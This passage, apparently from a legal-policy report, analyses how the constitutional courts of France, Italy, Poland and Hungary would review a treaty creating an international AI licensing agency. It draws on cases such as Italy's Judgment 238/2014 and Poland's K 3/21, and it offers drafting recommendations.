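None of these decisions concerned a body like version C of the example agency. The Maastricht decision supports the case for joining it, because it allows France to join organisations that make binding decisions. The Canadian precedent helps less than it seems to, because that tribunal could make France pay but could not forbid anything, whereas the agency could forbid a company in Paris from training a model.

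The Council's decision would depend largely on whether it saw licensing as economic regulation or as a matter of national security. If the agency licensed only commercial developers, France could argue that the agency resembled the authorities that approve medicines. That argument would be much weaker if the agency could also refuse a licence to a military laboratory, or if a majority of members could change the threshold against France's vote. Exempting defence work would strengthen the argument but leave out some of the systems that other countries fear most. A French government that wanted version C would do well to seek a constitutional amendment from the start, because the Council's past decisions don't reliably show how it would rule.

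Version A would probably need no constitutional amendment, since it creates only duties to inform. Version B would probably need none if French officials ordered and led the inspections, but it would need one if inspectors could work alone while French authorities were available. Version C would probably need one, especially if it covered military systems or let a majority change the licensing rules. All three versions should let France leave.

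## Review in Italy: counter-limits from Frontini to Taricco

Italy's parliament can use an ordinary statute to approve a treaty that limits national sovereignty, without the constitutional amendment that France may need or the two-thirds majority that Germany sometimes requires. The Constitutional Court usually reviews the statute much later, if at all. Members of parliament cannot refer a treaty to it before ratification, and voters cannot complain to it directly. In most cases, a judge hearing an ordinary lawsuit doubts that a statute is constitutional and asks the court to decide. The court might therefore first review the statute approving an AI treaty only after the agency had started work and someone had sued.

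### Consent given in advance

Under Article 11 of the 1948 constitution, Italy agrees, on equal terms with other states, to limits on its sovereignty that are necessary for peace and justice among nations. The drafters were thinking mainly of the United Nations, but the Constitutional Court later applied the article to the European Communities. It reasoned that Article 11 already allowed such limits, so parliament could accept them by a simple majority.

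As under Germany's rule on collective security, an AI treaty could plausibly claim to serve peace. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China special rights, but unequal votes alone would probably not rule out an AI agency under Article 11, despite the words "on equal terms". The court treats the UN as an organisation covered by that article, although five states have a veto in its Security Council.

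The court worked out the limits of this consent in three cases about charges on farm trade:

- **Frontini (judgment 183/1973).** Importers objected to levies that European regulations had imposed without an Italian statute. The court upheld the levies. It added that Article 11 does not let European institutions violate the fundamental principles of the constitution or inalienable human rights. It thought this very unlikely to happen, but if it did, the court would review the statute approving the treaty.
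- **Granital (170/1984).** Until then, a judge who found that a newer Italian statute contradicted a European regulation had to ask the Constitutional Court to strike the statute down. Now any judge had to apply the regulation and ignore the statute. The Constitutional Court kept for itself the cases in which fundamental principles were at stake.
- **Fragd (232/1989).** The European Court of Justice sometimes declared a charge invalid only for the future, so even a company that had challenged it successfully could not get its money back. The Italian court said it could test a single European rule, as European institutions applied it, against the right to a court. It struck nothing down, because the point did not affect the outcome of that case.

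Italian lawyers call these reserved principles "counter-limits" because they limit the limits on sovereignty that Article 11 allows. Fragd makes the Italian test stricter than the German one in one respect. German judges review EU rules against basic rights only if European protection of those rights has generally declined, whereas in Italy a single rule that violates them may be enough.

Italy also protects treaties against later statutes better than Germany does. Since 2001, Article 117 of the Italian constitution has required legislation to respect international obligations, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that does not. It could therefore strike down a law exempting Italian laboratories from AI inspections required by a treaty. Under the German court's 2015 tax ruling, Germany could generally pass an equivalent law if the treaty had transferred no sovereign powers.

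### Three deported men and a ruling from The Hague

The court described counter-limits for four decades before first using them against an international rule. It did so in 2014, against a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

States are normally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts over their official acts. In 2004 Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, made an exception for international crimes and let a man whom German forces had deported to forced labour sue Germany. Other victims also sued, and Germany brought a case against Italy at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). On 3 February 2012 the ICJ held, by twelve votes to three, that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. It found no established exception for the crimes of armed forces in wartime, however serious. It also held that immunity does not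 conflict with the ban on such crimes, because immunity only determines whether a court may hear the case. The ICJ recognised that its ruling might leave the victims without a judicial remedy, and suggested that the two governments negotiate.

Italy's parliament complied with a statute of January 2013 that required judges to drop such cases at any stage and allowed the losing state to reopen final judgments. The Court of Cassation also gave up its exception.

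But the Tribunal of Florence still had three claims to decide. German forces had deported one man to Mauthausen in June 1944, and he was freed a year later. They had seized another in September 1943, and he died in a camp at Kahla, where he is buried in a mass grave with about six thousand others. They had taken the third from a hospital in Verona and sent him to a subcamp of Buchenwald. Germany did not dispute the crimes but insisted on its immunity. The tribunal asked the Constitutional Court whether it had to turn the claimants away.

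### Judgment 238/2014

The Constitutional Court answered on 22 October 2014 that it did not. Its reasoning, in the translation published as Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014*, has four main steps:

1. The ICJ has the authority to interpret international law, and no Italian court may second-guess its reading of the rule on immunity.
2. Customary international law enters the Italian legal order automatically under Article 10 of the constitution, but not where it conflicts with fundamental principles or inviolable rights. The Constitutional Court alone decides whether there is such a conflict.
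3. The right to a court is one of those principles. The law can restrict it only for an overriding public interest, which judges must assess rigorously in the particular case.
4. Immunity can justify a restriction if it really protects a state's governmental functions. Deportation, slave labour and massacres are not a lawful exercise of those functions, and Germany itself had confirmed that the victims had no other judicial remedy. Immunity would therefore have sacrificed their right completely.

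The court concluded that this part of the immunity rule had never entered Italian law, so it had nothing to strike down. It did strike down the 2013 provision. It also annulled the 1957 statute giving effect to the UN Charter, but only so far as that statute obliged Italian judges to follow the ICJ's ruling on these crimes. The court stressed that Italy still had to comply with the ICJ's judgments in every other case.

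The third step is the weakest. The court said it found no public interest that might outweigh the victims' rights, yet Article 11 commits Italy to peaceful relations under law, and obeying the UN's main court is obviously part of that. The judges could still have ruled for the victims after weighing this interest, since men in their eighties and nineties had waited almost seventy years and no other court would hear them. By hardly weighing it, they made the result easier for others to copy. In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court cited the Italian judgment when it claimed the right not to carry out rulings of the European Court of Human Rights.

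### Who pays for German crimes

The judgment let victims sue but did not make Germany pay. Successful claimants tried to seize German state property in Italy, and a court authorised the auction of several buildings. On 29 April 2022 Germany brought a second case in The Hague and requested an urgent order to protect its property.

The next day, the Italian government issued a decree that set up a compensation fund and ended enforcement proceedings against Germany. The International Court of Justice (2022) announced that Germany had withdrawn its urgent request, agreeing that the decree dealt with its "central concern". The decree's original text, reprinted in *LEGGI ED ALTRI ATTI NORMATIVI* (2022), gave the fund 20 million euros for 2023 and about 11.8 million for each of the next three years. The fund covers crimes committed in Italy or against Italian citizens. Under the implementing rules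 in *Decreto 28 giugno 2023* (2023), claimants must have started their lawsuit by 28 June 2023.

A judge in Rome asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could cut off enforcement in this way, and in judgment 159/2023 the court held that it could. It distinguished immunity from being sued, the subject of the 2014 judgment, from a state's narrower immunity against seizure of its property. According to the court's press release (Corte costituzionale 2023), the fund made up for the loss of enforcement because it would pay victims the full amount awarded by a final judgment. The money would come from Italian taxpayers. The court also took account of a 1961 agreement in which Italy had accepted German compensation as a final settlement.

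This compromise nearly ended the dispute. In December 2024 Germany asked the ICJ to suspend the second case until Italian courts had finished related proceedings, and Italy did not object. Germany expected those proceedings to confirm that Italy's rules complied with international law, which might let the two countries drop the case by agreement. The International Court of Justice's order, *Questions of Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2024), suspended the case until either country notifies the court.

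But the fund excluded foreigners who had suffered abroad, and some of them already had enforceable judgments. In 1944 German forces killed 218 civilians in the Greek village of Distomo. A Greek court awarded damages in 1997, but the Greek justice minister did not authorise enforcement, so the claimants had the judgment recognised in Italy. They then tried to seize money they said Italian railway companies owed to Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway. Facchinetti (2024), in *Immunità dalle misure di esecuzione, Fondo di ristoro per le vittime*, observed that the Greek claimants seemed worse off than Italian victims.

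On 8 April 2026 the Corte di Cassazione (2026) ruled in their favour. It reasoned that the Constitutional Court had accepted the rule ending enforcement only because the fund replaced it, so the rule could not apply to people the fund excludes. But the Greek creditors have not yet received any money. In a separate case, a Rome court held in 2025 that Deutsche Bahn is legally distinct from the German state and does not owe the state's debts. An appeal is pending. Greek lawyers warned that Germany might return to The Hague or that Italy might pass a new law, according to The Brussels Times' *Italy* (2026).

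The Court of Cassation's decision puts Germany's 2024 expectation in doubt, since Italian courts have not confirmed the whole compromise. Italian courts also continue to issue judgments against Germany. In November 2026, a court in Florence awarded more than 1.18 million euros to the heir of a survivor of the massacre at Sant'Anna di Stazzema, as Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sant'Anna di Stazzema* (2026) reports.

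The 2014 judgment may soon affect Russia too. A Ukrainian woman whose husband died in a rocket attack by Luhansk separatists in 2014 wants the Rome Court of Appeal to recognise a Ukrainian judgment against Russia. Conte (2026), in *Dalla memoria dei crimini nazisti alla guerra in Ucraina*, reports that her lawyer relies on the Constitutional Court's reasoning. If she succeeds, Italy could face a dispute with a government much less willing than Germany's to negotiate a settlement.

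### Champagne, VAT and the clock

The other major conflict began with a prosecution in Cuneo, in north-western Italy, where Ivo Taricco and several others were accused of evading VAT on champagne. In Italy a prosecution generally had to reach a final judgment within a fixed limitation period. Procedural steps could restart this period, but usually could not extend its total length by more than a quarter. Complicated fraud cases, with two possible appeals, often ran out of time.

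Part of the EU's revenue comes from VAT, and its treaties require member states to fight fraud against its budget effectively. In September 2015 the EU's Court of Justice therefore told Italian judges to ignore the cap on limitation periods if it prevented effective punishment in "a significant number of cases of serious fraud". The court considered limitation periods procedural, so it saw no problem with applying the longer period to old offences.

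Italian law treats limitation periods as part of the rules on punishment itself. Under Article 25 of the constitution, nobody may be punished except under a law that was in force before the act, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences. The new rule seemed to fail both requirements, because it could revive the risk of punishment for people who had relied on the shorter period, and no judge could say how many cases were "significant".

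Several Italian courts referred the problem to the Constitutional Court, which sent questions to the Court of Justice in order 24/2017 before ruling. The Constitutional Court asked whether Italian judges had to ignore the cap even if doing so violated a supreme principle of their constitution, and explained at length why it thought they did not. It politely made clear that, if the Court of Justice disagreed, it might refuse to apply the rule by declaring part of the statute approving the EU treaties unconstitutional.

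The Court of Justice gave way on the main point in December 2017. Italian judges still had to ignore the cap in principle, unless doing so would make the criminal law too uncertain or apply harsher rules retroactively. The Court based this exception on the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which, like the Italian constitution, requires a legal basis for every punishment. It therefore did not have to concede that a national constitution could override EU law.

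In judgment 115/2018 the Constitutional Court then held that the rule was too vague to apply in Italy, even to offences committed after 2015. The court did not need to use counter-limits, since EU law now allowed this result. But it insisted that it alone decides whether a European rule violates a supreme principle of the Italian constitution, so it and the Court of Justice agreed on the outcome but not fully on which of them has final authority.

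### Why only one dispute ended in agreement

The Constitutional Court could ask the Court of Justice to reconsider, but national courts cannot refer questions to the ICJ. The ICJ's ruling was already final by 2014, so the Constitutional Court had to either follow it or refuse.

The content of the two rules mattered at least as much. Italy's ban on vague and retroactive punishment has a close equivalent in EU law, so the Court of Justice could protect it without abandoning its own principles. The ICJ had found no exception to immunity for victims who had nowhere else to sue. It would have had to change its account of customary law to accommodate Italy, to the disadvantage of Germany, which had won the case.

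The Court of Justice could also compromise more easily, because it could let some VAT fraudsters escape punishment and still keep the general duty to fight fraud. Letting one court put questions to the other does not guarantee agreement, as the German bond-purchase case shows, but it gives both a chance to find a narrower solution before either has committed itself. In the immunity dispute, the governments found such a solution only after the Italian court had refused to comply, and it cost Italy money.

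### Two clauses for an AI agency

Suppose the treaty provides that "The agency and its property are immune from every form of legal process in the member states." The 2014 exception covers war crimes and crimes against humanity, so it would not directly defeat this clause in a case about a wrongly refused licence. But the Constitutional Court's general test applies to any restriction on the right to a court, and after Fragd a claimant would not have to show that the treaty as a whole protects rights badly.

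The immunity clause should pass review if the treaty offers a real alternative remedy. The agency has a good reason for immunity because it needs uniform decisions as much as Eurocontrol did. A tribunal that meets the German requirements for remedies would probably satisfy the Italian court too. For damage claims, the 2023 judgment suggests that a fund that pays awards in full can replace enforcement against the agency's property.

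The Greek creditors' case shows that the alternative remedy has to be open to everyone the immunity affects. If an inspector starts a fire in a Milan data centre, it may injure a technician and destroy a Greek company's data. If the fund compensated only Italian residents, the Italian court might limit the immunity to claims by people the fund covers, and the Greek company could then seize the agency's property in Italy.

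A treaty could include the clause "Members shall punish anyone who trains a model with dangerous capabilities, as defined in the agency's current technical standards." Italy could ratify the treaty, but its judges could not convict anyone on that clause alone. If parliament merely copied the clause into a statute, the offence would have much the same defect as the Taricco rule, because a developer might not know before training whether a model's capabilities would count as dangerous.

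As in Germany, parliament itself should instead define the offence, such as starting a run of more than 10^26 operations without a licence, and set the penalties. The agency could then settle technical details in its standards, such as how to count operations. Italian law already allows this kind of division, for example when an authority updates the list of banned drugs. A stricter standard should apply only to runs that begin after it is published. The same precautions make sense for heavy fines, because the Constitutional Court extends much of this protection to administrative penalties that amount to punishment.

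The agency's tribunal should be able to interpret the agency's rules in light of basic rights when national courts put questions to it. Otherwise, it might have to give the Italian judges an answer they could not accept.

Italy could approve all three versions of the example agency by ordinary statute, and version A would raise almost no problems under the counter-limits. Version B's immunity would require an alternative remedy open to everyone its inspectors might harm. Version C would also require precisely defined offences that apply only to future conduct.

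## Review in Poland and Hungary: sovereignty and constitutional identity

Italy could join an AI agency by a simple majority. Poland usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament before an outside body can exercise powers there, and Hungary's constitution provides for such powers only within the EU. Polish and Hungarian courts have also ruled against European law in ways that many lawyers consider politically directed. A treaty drafter in either country therefore has to ask both what the limits are and how far to trust the court that applies them.

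### Two thirds, or a referendum

Article 90 of Poland's 1997 constitution allows a treaty to delegate powers of state organs to an international organisation "in relation to certain matters". The Sejm (the lower chamber) and the Senate must each consent by two thirds of the votes, with at least half of their members present. This requirement is easier to meet than the German one, which in effect counts absent members as votes against.

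The Sejm can also vote by an absolute majority to hold a referendum, whose result is binding if more than half of the electorate takes part. Poland approved EU membership this way in 2003. The governing coalition is well short of a two-thirds majority, so it would need opposition votes or a referendum to approve an AI treaty that delegated powers.

Other important treaties need only an ordinary statute. In 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal, Poland's constitutional court, accepted an ordinary statute for the EU treaty change that allowed the euro area's permanent rescue fund, because the change gave the EU no new powers. A treaty that only required reports to an AI agency could probably be ratified the same way.

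Article E of Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, lets the country exercise some of its powers jointly with other EU members through the EU's institutions. A treaty for this purpose needs the votes of two thirds of all members of parliament, or 133 of 199. Article Q covers other treaties, but it does not provide for an outside body, such as a worldwide AI agency, to exercise Hungarian powers.

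### The Polish judgments of 2005 and 2010

Members of the Sejm who opposed EU membership challenged the accession treaty, and on 11 May 2005 the tribunal upheld it. The judges read "certain matters" to mean that Poland may not delegate all the powers of a state organ, all powers in a field, or the core powers that an organ needs to do its job.

They also held that the constitution remains Poland's supreme law, above EU law. If the two conflicted and no interpretation could reconcile them, Poland would have to amend its constitution, seek a change in EU law or leave the Union.

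On 24 November 2010 the tribunal upheld the Lisbon Treaty too, after members of both chambers of parliament challenged it. This time it used the term "constitutional identity" and drew partly on the German Lisbon judgment of 2009. It listed matters that Poland may not transfer, including the basic principles of the constitution, the protection of human dignity, democratic government and the rule of law. Poland also may not give an outside body the power to amend the constitution or to decide the extent of that body's own powers.

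Nobody seriously questioned the tribunal's independence in those years. An AI treaty with a defined mandate and a right to withdraw would probably have been acceptable under both judgments.

### How the tribunal changed

The tribunal has 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects. In October 2015, shortly before losing power, a centrist majority elected five new judges. The national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) then won the election, refused to recognise any of the five and elected five of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in. As Aleks Szczerbiak recounts in Notes from Poland's *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026), the tribunal ruled that three of the earlier elections were lawful, so only two of PiS's five choices were valid. PiS did not accept the ruling, and three of its appointees sat as judges in seats to which others had already been lawfully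 elected.

A year later Julia Przyłębska, a PiS nominee, became the tribunal's president. Eight of the 14 judges at the meeting that put her forward refused to vote because a colleague was absent. The constitution requires a majority of the judges to support a candidate.

PiS also changed how Poland appoints and disciplines ordinary judges. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights objected. The tribunal responded with four rulings between July 2021 and March 2022.

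| Ruling | Who asked | What the tribunal held unconstitutional |
|---|---|---|
| P 7/20, 14 July 2021 | The Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber | EU treaty rules, so far as they let the Court of Justice issue interim orders on the organisation and jurisdiction of Polish courts |
| K 3/21, 7 October 2021 | Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki | Parts of Articles 1, 2, 4 and 19 of the EU Treaty, as the Court of Justice interprets them |
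| K 6/21, 24 November 2021 | Prosecutor General Zbigniew Ziobro | The right to a fair trial in the human rights convention, so far as it treats the tribunal as a court and lets Strasbourg review the election of its judges |
| K 7/21, 10 March 2022 | Ziobro | The same right, so far as it lets Strasbourg or Polish courts assess the rules for appointing judges, or protects a judge's administrative post |

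K 3/21 is the best known of these rulings. The tribunal held that integration had reached a "new stage" in which EU bodies acted outside their powers, the Polish constitution was no longer supreme, and Poland could not function as a sovereign democratic state. It rejected the EU treaties only so far as they led to that result. It did not declare them void or tell Poland to leave the EU, though press reports often made the ruling sound broader than it was.

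In the more practical part of its ruling, the tribunal held that EU law could not authorise Polish judges to bypass the constitution, apply repealed statutes, or review whether the state had properly appointed another judge. Two members dissented.

K 6/21 followed a lawsuit by Xero Flor, a turf grower that wanted more compensation for damage by wild animals. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court found that the company's case had not been heard by a lawful tribunal, because one of the three disputed judges had taken part. The Polish tribunal responded by ruling, in effect, that the Strasbourg court had no authority to review whether the tribunal was lawful.

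### Three Hungarian decisions

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. It changed the rules so that it could nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's support, and enlarged the court from 11 to 15 judges. The Hungarian court's decisions are more cautious than the Polish tribunal's, and one of them is more important for an AI agency than any of the Polish decisions.

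Decision 22/2016 arose from an EU plan to distribute asylum seekers among the member states. Hungary's ombudsman asked the court how far such plans could bind the country. The court held that it may examine whether the joint exercise of powers through the EU violates human dignity or another fundamental right, Hungary's sovereignty, or its constitutional identity. It cited the German case law at length but defined identity much more loosely, with no closed list of values. It said that this identity is rooted in Hungary's "historical constitution" and that the Fundamental Law only recognises it. The court did not rule on the asylum plan.

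The timing of the court's decision attracted criticism. A government referendum against the plan had failed in October for lack of valid votes, and a constitutional amendment on identity had fallen two votes short in November. Three weeks after the amendment failed, the court answered the ombudsman's request, which had been waiting for almost a year. Gábor Halmai, a Hungarian constitutional scholar, called the result an abuse of constitutional identity. In 2018 Fidesz had enough votes again and wrote identity into the Fundamental Law.

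Decision 9/2018 concerned the Unified Patent Court agreement, which the German court later stopped because too few members of parliament had voted. The Hungarian court objected to the agreement's content. The patent court was not an EU institution and the EU treaties did not provide for it, so Article E did not cover it. The agreement would also have removed a class of private disputes from Hungarian courts and from constitutional review. The judges held that parliament could not put such an agreement into Hungarian law under the Fundamental Law as it stood. Hungary had signed the agreement in 2013 but was not a member when the patent court opened in 2023.

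This reasoning does not seem to depend on party politics. An independent court could easily have reached the same result, and the German judges also thought the agreement changed the constitution in substance.

Hungary's Constitutional Court issued Decision 32/2021 in response to a question from the justice minister. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Hungary's practice of removing migrants across the Serbian border without a proper procedure, and the minister asked whether Hungary could carry out a ruling that might leave foreigners in the country indefinitely. The Hungarian court held that where the EU exercises a shared power incompletely, Hungary may exercise it until the EU does so effectively. If the EU's incomplete exercise of the power harms the identity of people living in Hungary, the state must protect them.

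But the judges refused to review the European judgment or the primacy of EU law, and did not say whether the EU's asylum rules were in fact incomplete. The government got a useful argument but not the ruling it wanted. It kept its border policy, and in June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary 200 million euros, plus 1 million euros for each further day until it complied.

### The answer from Luxembourg

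The European Commission sued Poland over the rulings of July and October 2021. On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission on every point in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23) (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* counts this as the fifth infringement judgment against Poland over judicial independence and the rule of law.

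The court found that the Polish rulings violated the right to effective judicial protection, because they stopped national courts from checking how judges had been appointed and denied that the interim orders were binding. It also found that the rulings disregarded the primacy, autonomy, effectiveness and uniform application of EU law. Poland could not use its constitutional identity to avoid complying with values such as judicial independence, which it had accepted when it joined the EU.

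The judges then said that no national court may decide for itself where the EU's powers end, and that a court with doubts must refer them to the Court of Justice. In *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, Wahl (2026) reads this as barring national courts from using identity review or ultra vires review to avoid the primacy of EU law. On that reading, the ruling applies to the German court as much as to the Polish one.

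In a separate finding that concerned only Poland, the EU court held that the constitutional tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because the appointments of three judges in December 2015 and of its president in December 2016 had broken fundamental Polish rules. *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reports that a former PiS prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" of power. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski told Courthouse News that the judgment weakens the authority of the tribunal's past rulings.

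### Who controls the courts in late 2026

Donald Tusk's centrist government, in office since December 2023, refused to publish the tribunal's rulings and largely ignored them. This year its majority in the Sejm began to fill the tribunal's vacant seats, but President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supports, declined to swear in several of the new judges. In May the tribunal, still under the old leadership, ruled that he did not have to (Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026)). The judges he had turned away took their oath in the Sejm instead, addressing it "towards the president".

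On 30 October the new judges entered the tribunal's building amid protests. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, relied on a rule that puts the judge with the longest judicial experience in charge when the leadership cannot act. She suspended the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy for a month (Jaraczewski, *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, 2026). On 26 November a disciplinary panel of three judges extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months. His lawyer argued that two of the three were not judges, because Poland's president had never received their oaths (Rzeczpospolita, *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego*, 2026).

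Święczkowski calls the new leaders "robed usurpers" and says he is still in charge. Nawrocki has refused to swear in five of the eight judges Tusk's coalition has chosen, according to Tilles (2026) in *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice*. The tribunal decided no citizens' complaints in 2026, and Korwin-Piotrowska blames Święczkowski for this (Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026)). In early December she announced reforms and a plan to clear 1,200 cases, starting with the oldest (Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026)).

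K 3/21 and the related rulings therefore still formally stand, but the government does not apply them, and the December 2025 judgment requires Polish courts to disregard them in matters of EU law. PiS still treats them as valid and could try to revive them if it won the next election.

Hungary changed faster. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in 2026 and now has a two-thirds majority of its own. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, for a constitutional amendment removing the country's president, Tamás Sulyok (Šaravanja (2026), in *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). Sulyok had presided over the Constitutional Court when it made all three decisions described above. Magyar also removed the court's then president, Péter Polt, a step that Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the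 Roots*, regards as perilous for the rule of law but necessary.

In August the court rejected three complaints by Fidesz against the new government's 17th constitutional amendment, saying it had no power to decide them (Novinky's *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany* (2026)). In 2013 Fidesz had restricted the court's review of amendments to procedural errors. Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a Tisza nominee, as the court's president in early November (Teraz.sk's *Maďarský parlament zvolil za predsedu Ústavného súdu Pála Sonnevenda* (2026)).

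A court's earlier decisions remain in force under a new president. The judges may now read constitutional identity more narrowly, but the government would be unwise to ignore the patent ruling, because its argument about the gap in the constitution does not depend on who made it.

### Did the German court give them cover?

R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech argued in 2019 that national courts should not claim a final say over EU law, because governments that control their courts will use the same claim. Hungarian judges had already quoted the German judges in 2016, and later events in Poland supported the argument. Morawiecki praised the German bond-purchase judgment of 2020 a year before he brought case K 3/21 to the tribunal, and the tribunal adopted the term "ultra vires", so a government accused of breaking EU law could say that it was only doing what Germany did.

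The German court's defenders reply that the resemblance is superficial. No party in Germany can choose the constitutional judges alone. The bond-purchase judgment went against the German government and parliament, whereas K 3/21 gave the Polish prime minister the ruling he had asked for. The German judges referred questions to the Court of Justice before ruling and objected to a particular programme, while the Polish tribunal referred none and condemned a whole "stage" of integration. The European Central Bank could satisfy the German court by giving better reasons, but the Court of Justice could have satisfied the Polish tribunal only by giving up its review of how Poland appoints judges.

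The defenders are right about these differences, and it is easy to overstate how much cover the German Constitutional Court gave Poland's tribunal. The Polish tribunal had already placed the constitution above EU law in 2005, when it was independent, so the judges of 2021 could cite their predecessors and had little need for German rulings.

But the defence lets every court that claims the final say judge whether it is independent enough to have it, and a captured court will always decide that it is. The Court of Justice avoided this problem in 2025 by denying the final say to all national courts. That is consistent, but it removes the outside check that defenders of the bond-purchase judgment wanted to keep.

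### A test from Romania

An argument over Romania showed how hard it is to tell a captured court from a mistaken one. In Decision 883 of 17 August 2026, a majority of the country's Constitutional Court upheld part of a law on the integrity of public officials. The provision ends officials' mandates over conflicts of interest established before the law existed. Two leaders of party groups in the European Parliament asked the Commission to make a 770 million euro payment conditional on what happened to the law.

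In Verfassungsblog's *Nobody Called Karlsruhe Captured* (2026), Cristian Pîrvulescu objects that they treated a badly reasoned judgment as the work of a captured court. He proposes four questions:

- How does the country select its judges?
- Do the rulings follow the wishes of the alleged captor?
- Can judges dissent, and do they?
- Does the court apply outside law that restrains the domestic majority?

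He thinks the Romanian court passes. It struck down other parts of the same law, its president dissented, and its ruling on officials' privacy matched the case law of the Court of Justice. Another article on Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the constitution's ban on retroactive laws should have settled the case the other way. Both views could be right, since a court can be independent and still decide an easy case wrongly.

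The questions work fairly well for Poland. The 2021 tribunal fails on selection, on its record in the government's cases and on outside law. But two of its members dissented in K 3/21, so dissent alone proves little. Selection is also harder to judge than Pîrvulescu suggests. He considers the Romanian procedure essentially German, although Romania's parliament can choose a judge without a two-thirds majority. Hungary, like Germany, requires one, but that protects the court only if no single party holds two thirds of the seats. Fidesz did for most of its time in power, and Tisza does now.

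### What a treaty can do about a directed court

A treaty cannot choose a member's judges, and it should not let the agency ignore rulings from courts that the agency considers captured. If it did, the agency would decide which national limits applied to it, and the German court would probably treat that as giving the agency the power to determine its own powers.

Careful drafting removes well-founded objections to an AI treaty, but a court under orders can still find unfounded ones. K 3/21 was largely about how the Court of Justice had interpreted a few broad words on effective legal protection, so precise terms would give such a court fewer grounds for objecting. For example, a clause giving the agency's decisions precedence should mention only national statutes. Poland's constitution already lets the law of an international organisation prevail over statutes if the treaty says so, but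 a clause covering "all national law" would include the constitution itself and invite another judgment like K 3/21.

The treaty can also hold members to their duties whatever the reason for a breach. A country that does not carry out a final ruling of the agency's tribunal within, say, 60 days could lose its vote, whether its government or a court is responsible. Nobody would then have to prove that the court was captured, which is slow, insulting and, as Romania shows, easy to get wrong.

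Any national court should be able to refer questions to the agency's tribunal, so that a constitutional court cannot prevent the tribunal from hearing a dispute. In Poland, ordinary judges kept referring questions to the EU Court of Justice, and disciplinary officers investigated some of them for doing so. The treaty should therefore forbid punishing a judge for a referral. If the treaty relies on national judges to approve searches, it should set a deadline for their decisions and require written reasons for a refusal.

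None of this helps if a country does not ratify. Poland's president signs its treaties and can first refer them to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2008 and 2009, President Lech Kaczyński delayed signing the Lisbon Treaty for about 18 months after parliament approved it. The agency should be able to start work even if a country of Poland's size has not ratified.

A favourable ruling would give an AI treaty little security in Poland today. If the tribunal's new leadership approved the treaty, President Nawrocki could say that no lawful court had approved it, and the government would say the same of a ruling by the old leadership. Approval by a large majority in parliament or by referendum would be harder to reject later.

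Both countries could accept version A of the example agency by ordinary statute. In Poland, version C would need a two-thirds majority in parliament or a referendum, and so would version B if its inspectors could enter on their own authority. In Hungary, version C would probably need a constitutional amendment, especially if only the agency's tribunal could review a refused licence. An amendment would also be a sensible precaution for version B if its inspectors had that power of entry.

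## Drafting a treaty for an AI agency that these courts could accept

No court has ruled on an AI agency, so the table below is a forecast based on cases about air-traffic charges, patents, government bonds and farm trade. The forecast is most reliable for version A, which resembles many existing bodies, and least reliable for version C, because none of the five courts has ruled on a worldwide body that can forbid a company's work.

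| Requirement | Version A: reports | Version B: inspections | Version C: licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of sovereign powers (Germany) | None, if German law imposes the duty to report | Only if inspectors enter on the agency's authority | Yes |
| Majority in Germany | Ordinary | Ordinary, but two thirds for a transfer closely tied to the EU | Ordinary, but two thirds if closely tied to the EU |
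| Mandate | List of information to collect | List of inspection powers | Licensing threshold with a fixed range |
| Parliament's remaining powers | No special rule | No armed officers | No armed officers or power to create crimes; new technologies only after a German statute |
| Money | Defined contribution | Also a cap on damages | Also a cap on damages |
| Legal remedies | Correction of false findings | A judge who can stop or limit a search | Also a fast, independent tribunal |
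| Conduct after ratification | Little risk of a breach | No demands beyond the list | Published reasons; full review of the mandate |
| Later German statute | Prevails | Prevails if German officials order inspections; otherwise probably not | Probably does not prevail |
| France | No amendment; a right to leave | Amendment if inspectors can work alone | Amendment probably necessary |
| Italy | Ordinary statute | Also a remedy for everyone harmed | Also precise offences for future conduct only |
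| Poland | Ordinary statute | Two thirds or a referendum if inspectors enter on the agency's authority | Two thirds or a referendum |
| Hungary | Ordinary statute | Amendment advisable if inspectors enter on the agency's authority | Amendment probably necessary |

Many of these requirements support one another. A narrow mandate, for example, is easier for the Bundestag to approve and for a tribunal to enforce. But on four points, a rule that satisfies a court could make the agency slower or weaker. Negotiators of treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons faced similar choices, and inspectors have worked under those treaties for decades.

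### How chemical weapons inspectors enter a German factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors visit chemical plants. Routine inspections cover plants that companies have to declare. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere, though no member is publicly known to have done so.

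The German procedure comes from a government bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), which became the implementing statute that August:

1. The company reports its chemicals to a German office, and the Foreign Office passes the data to The Hague.
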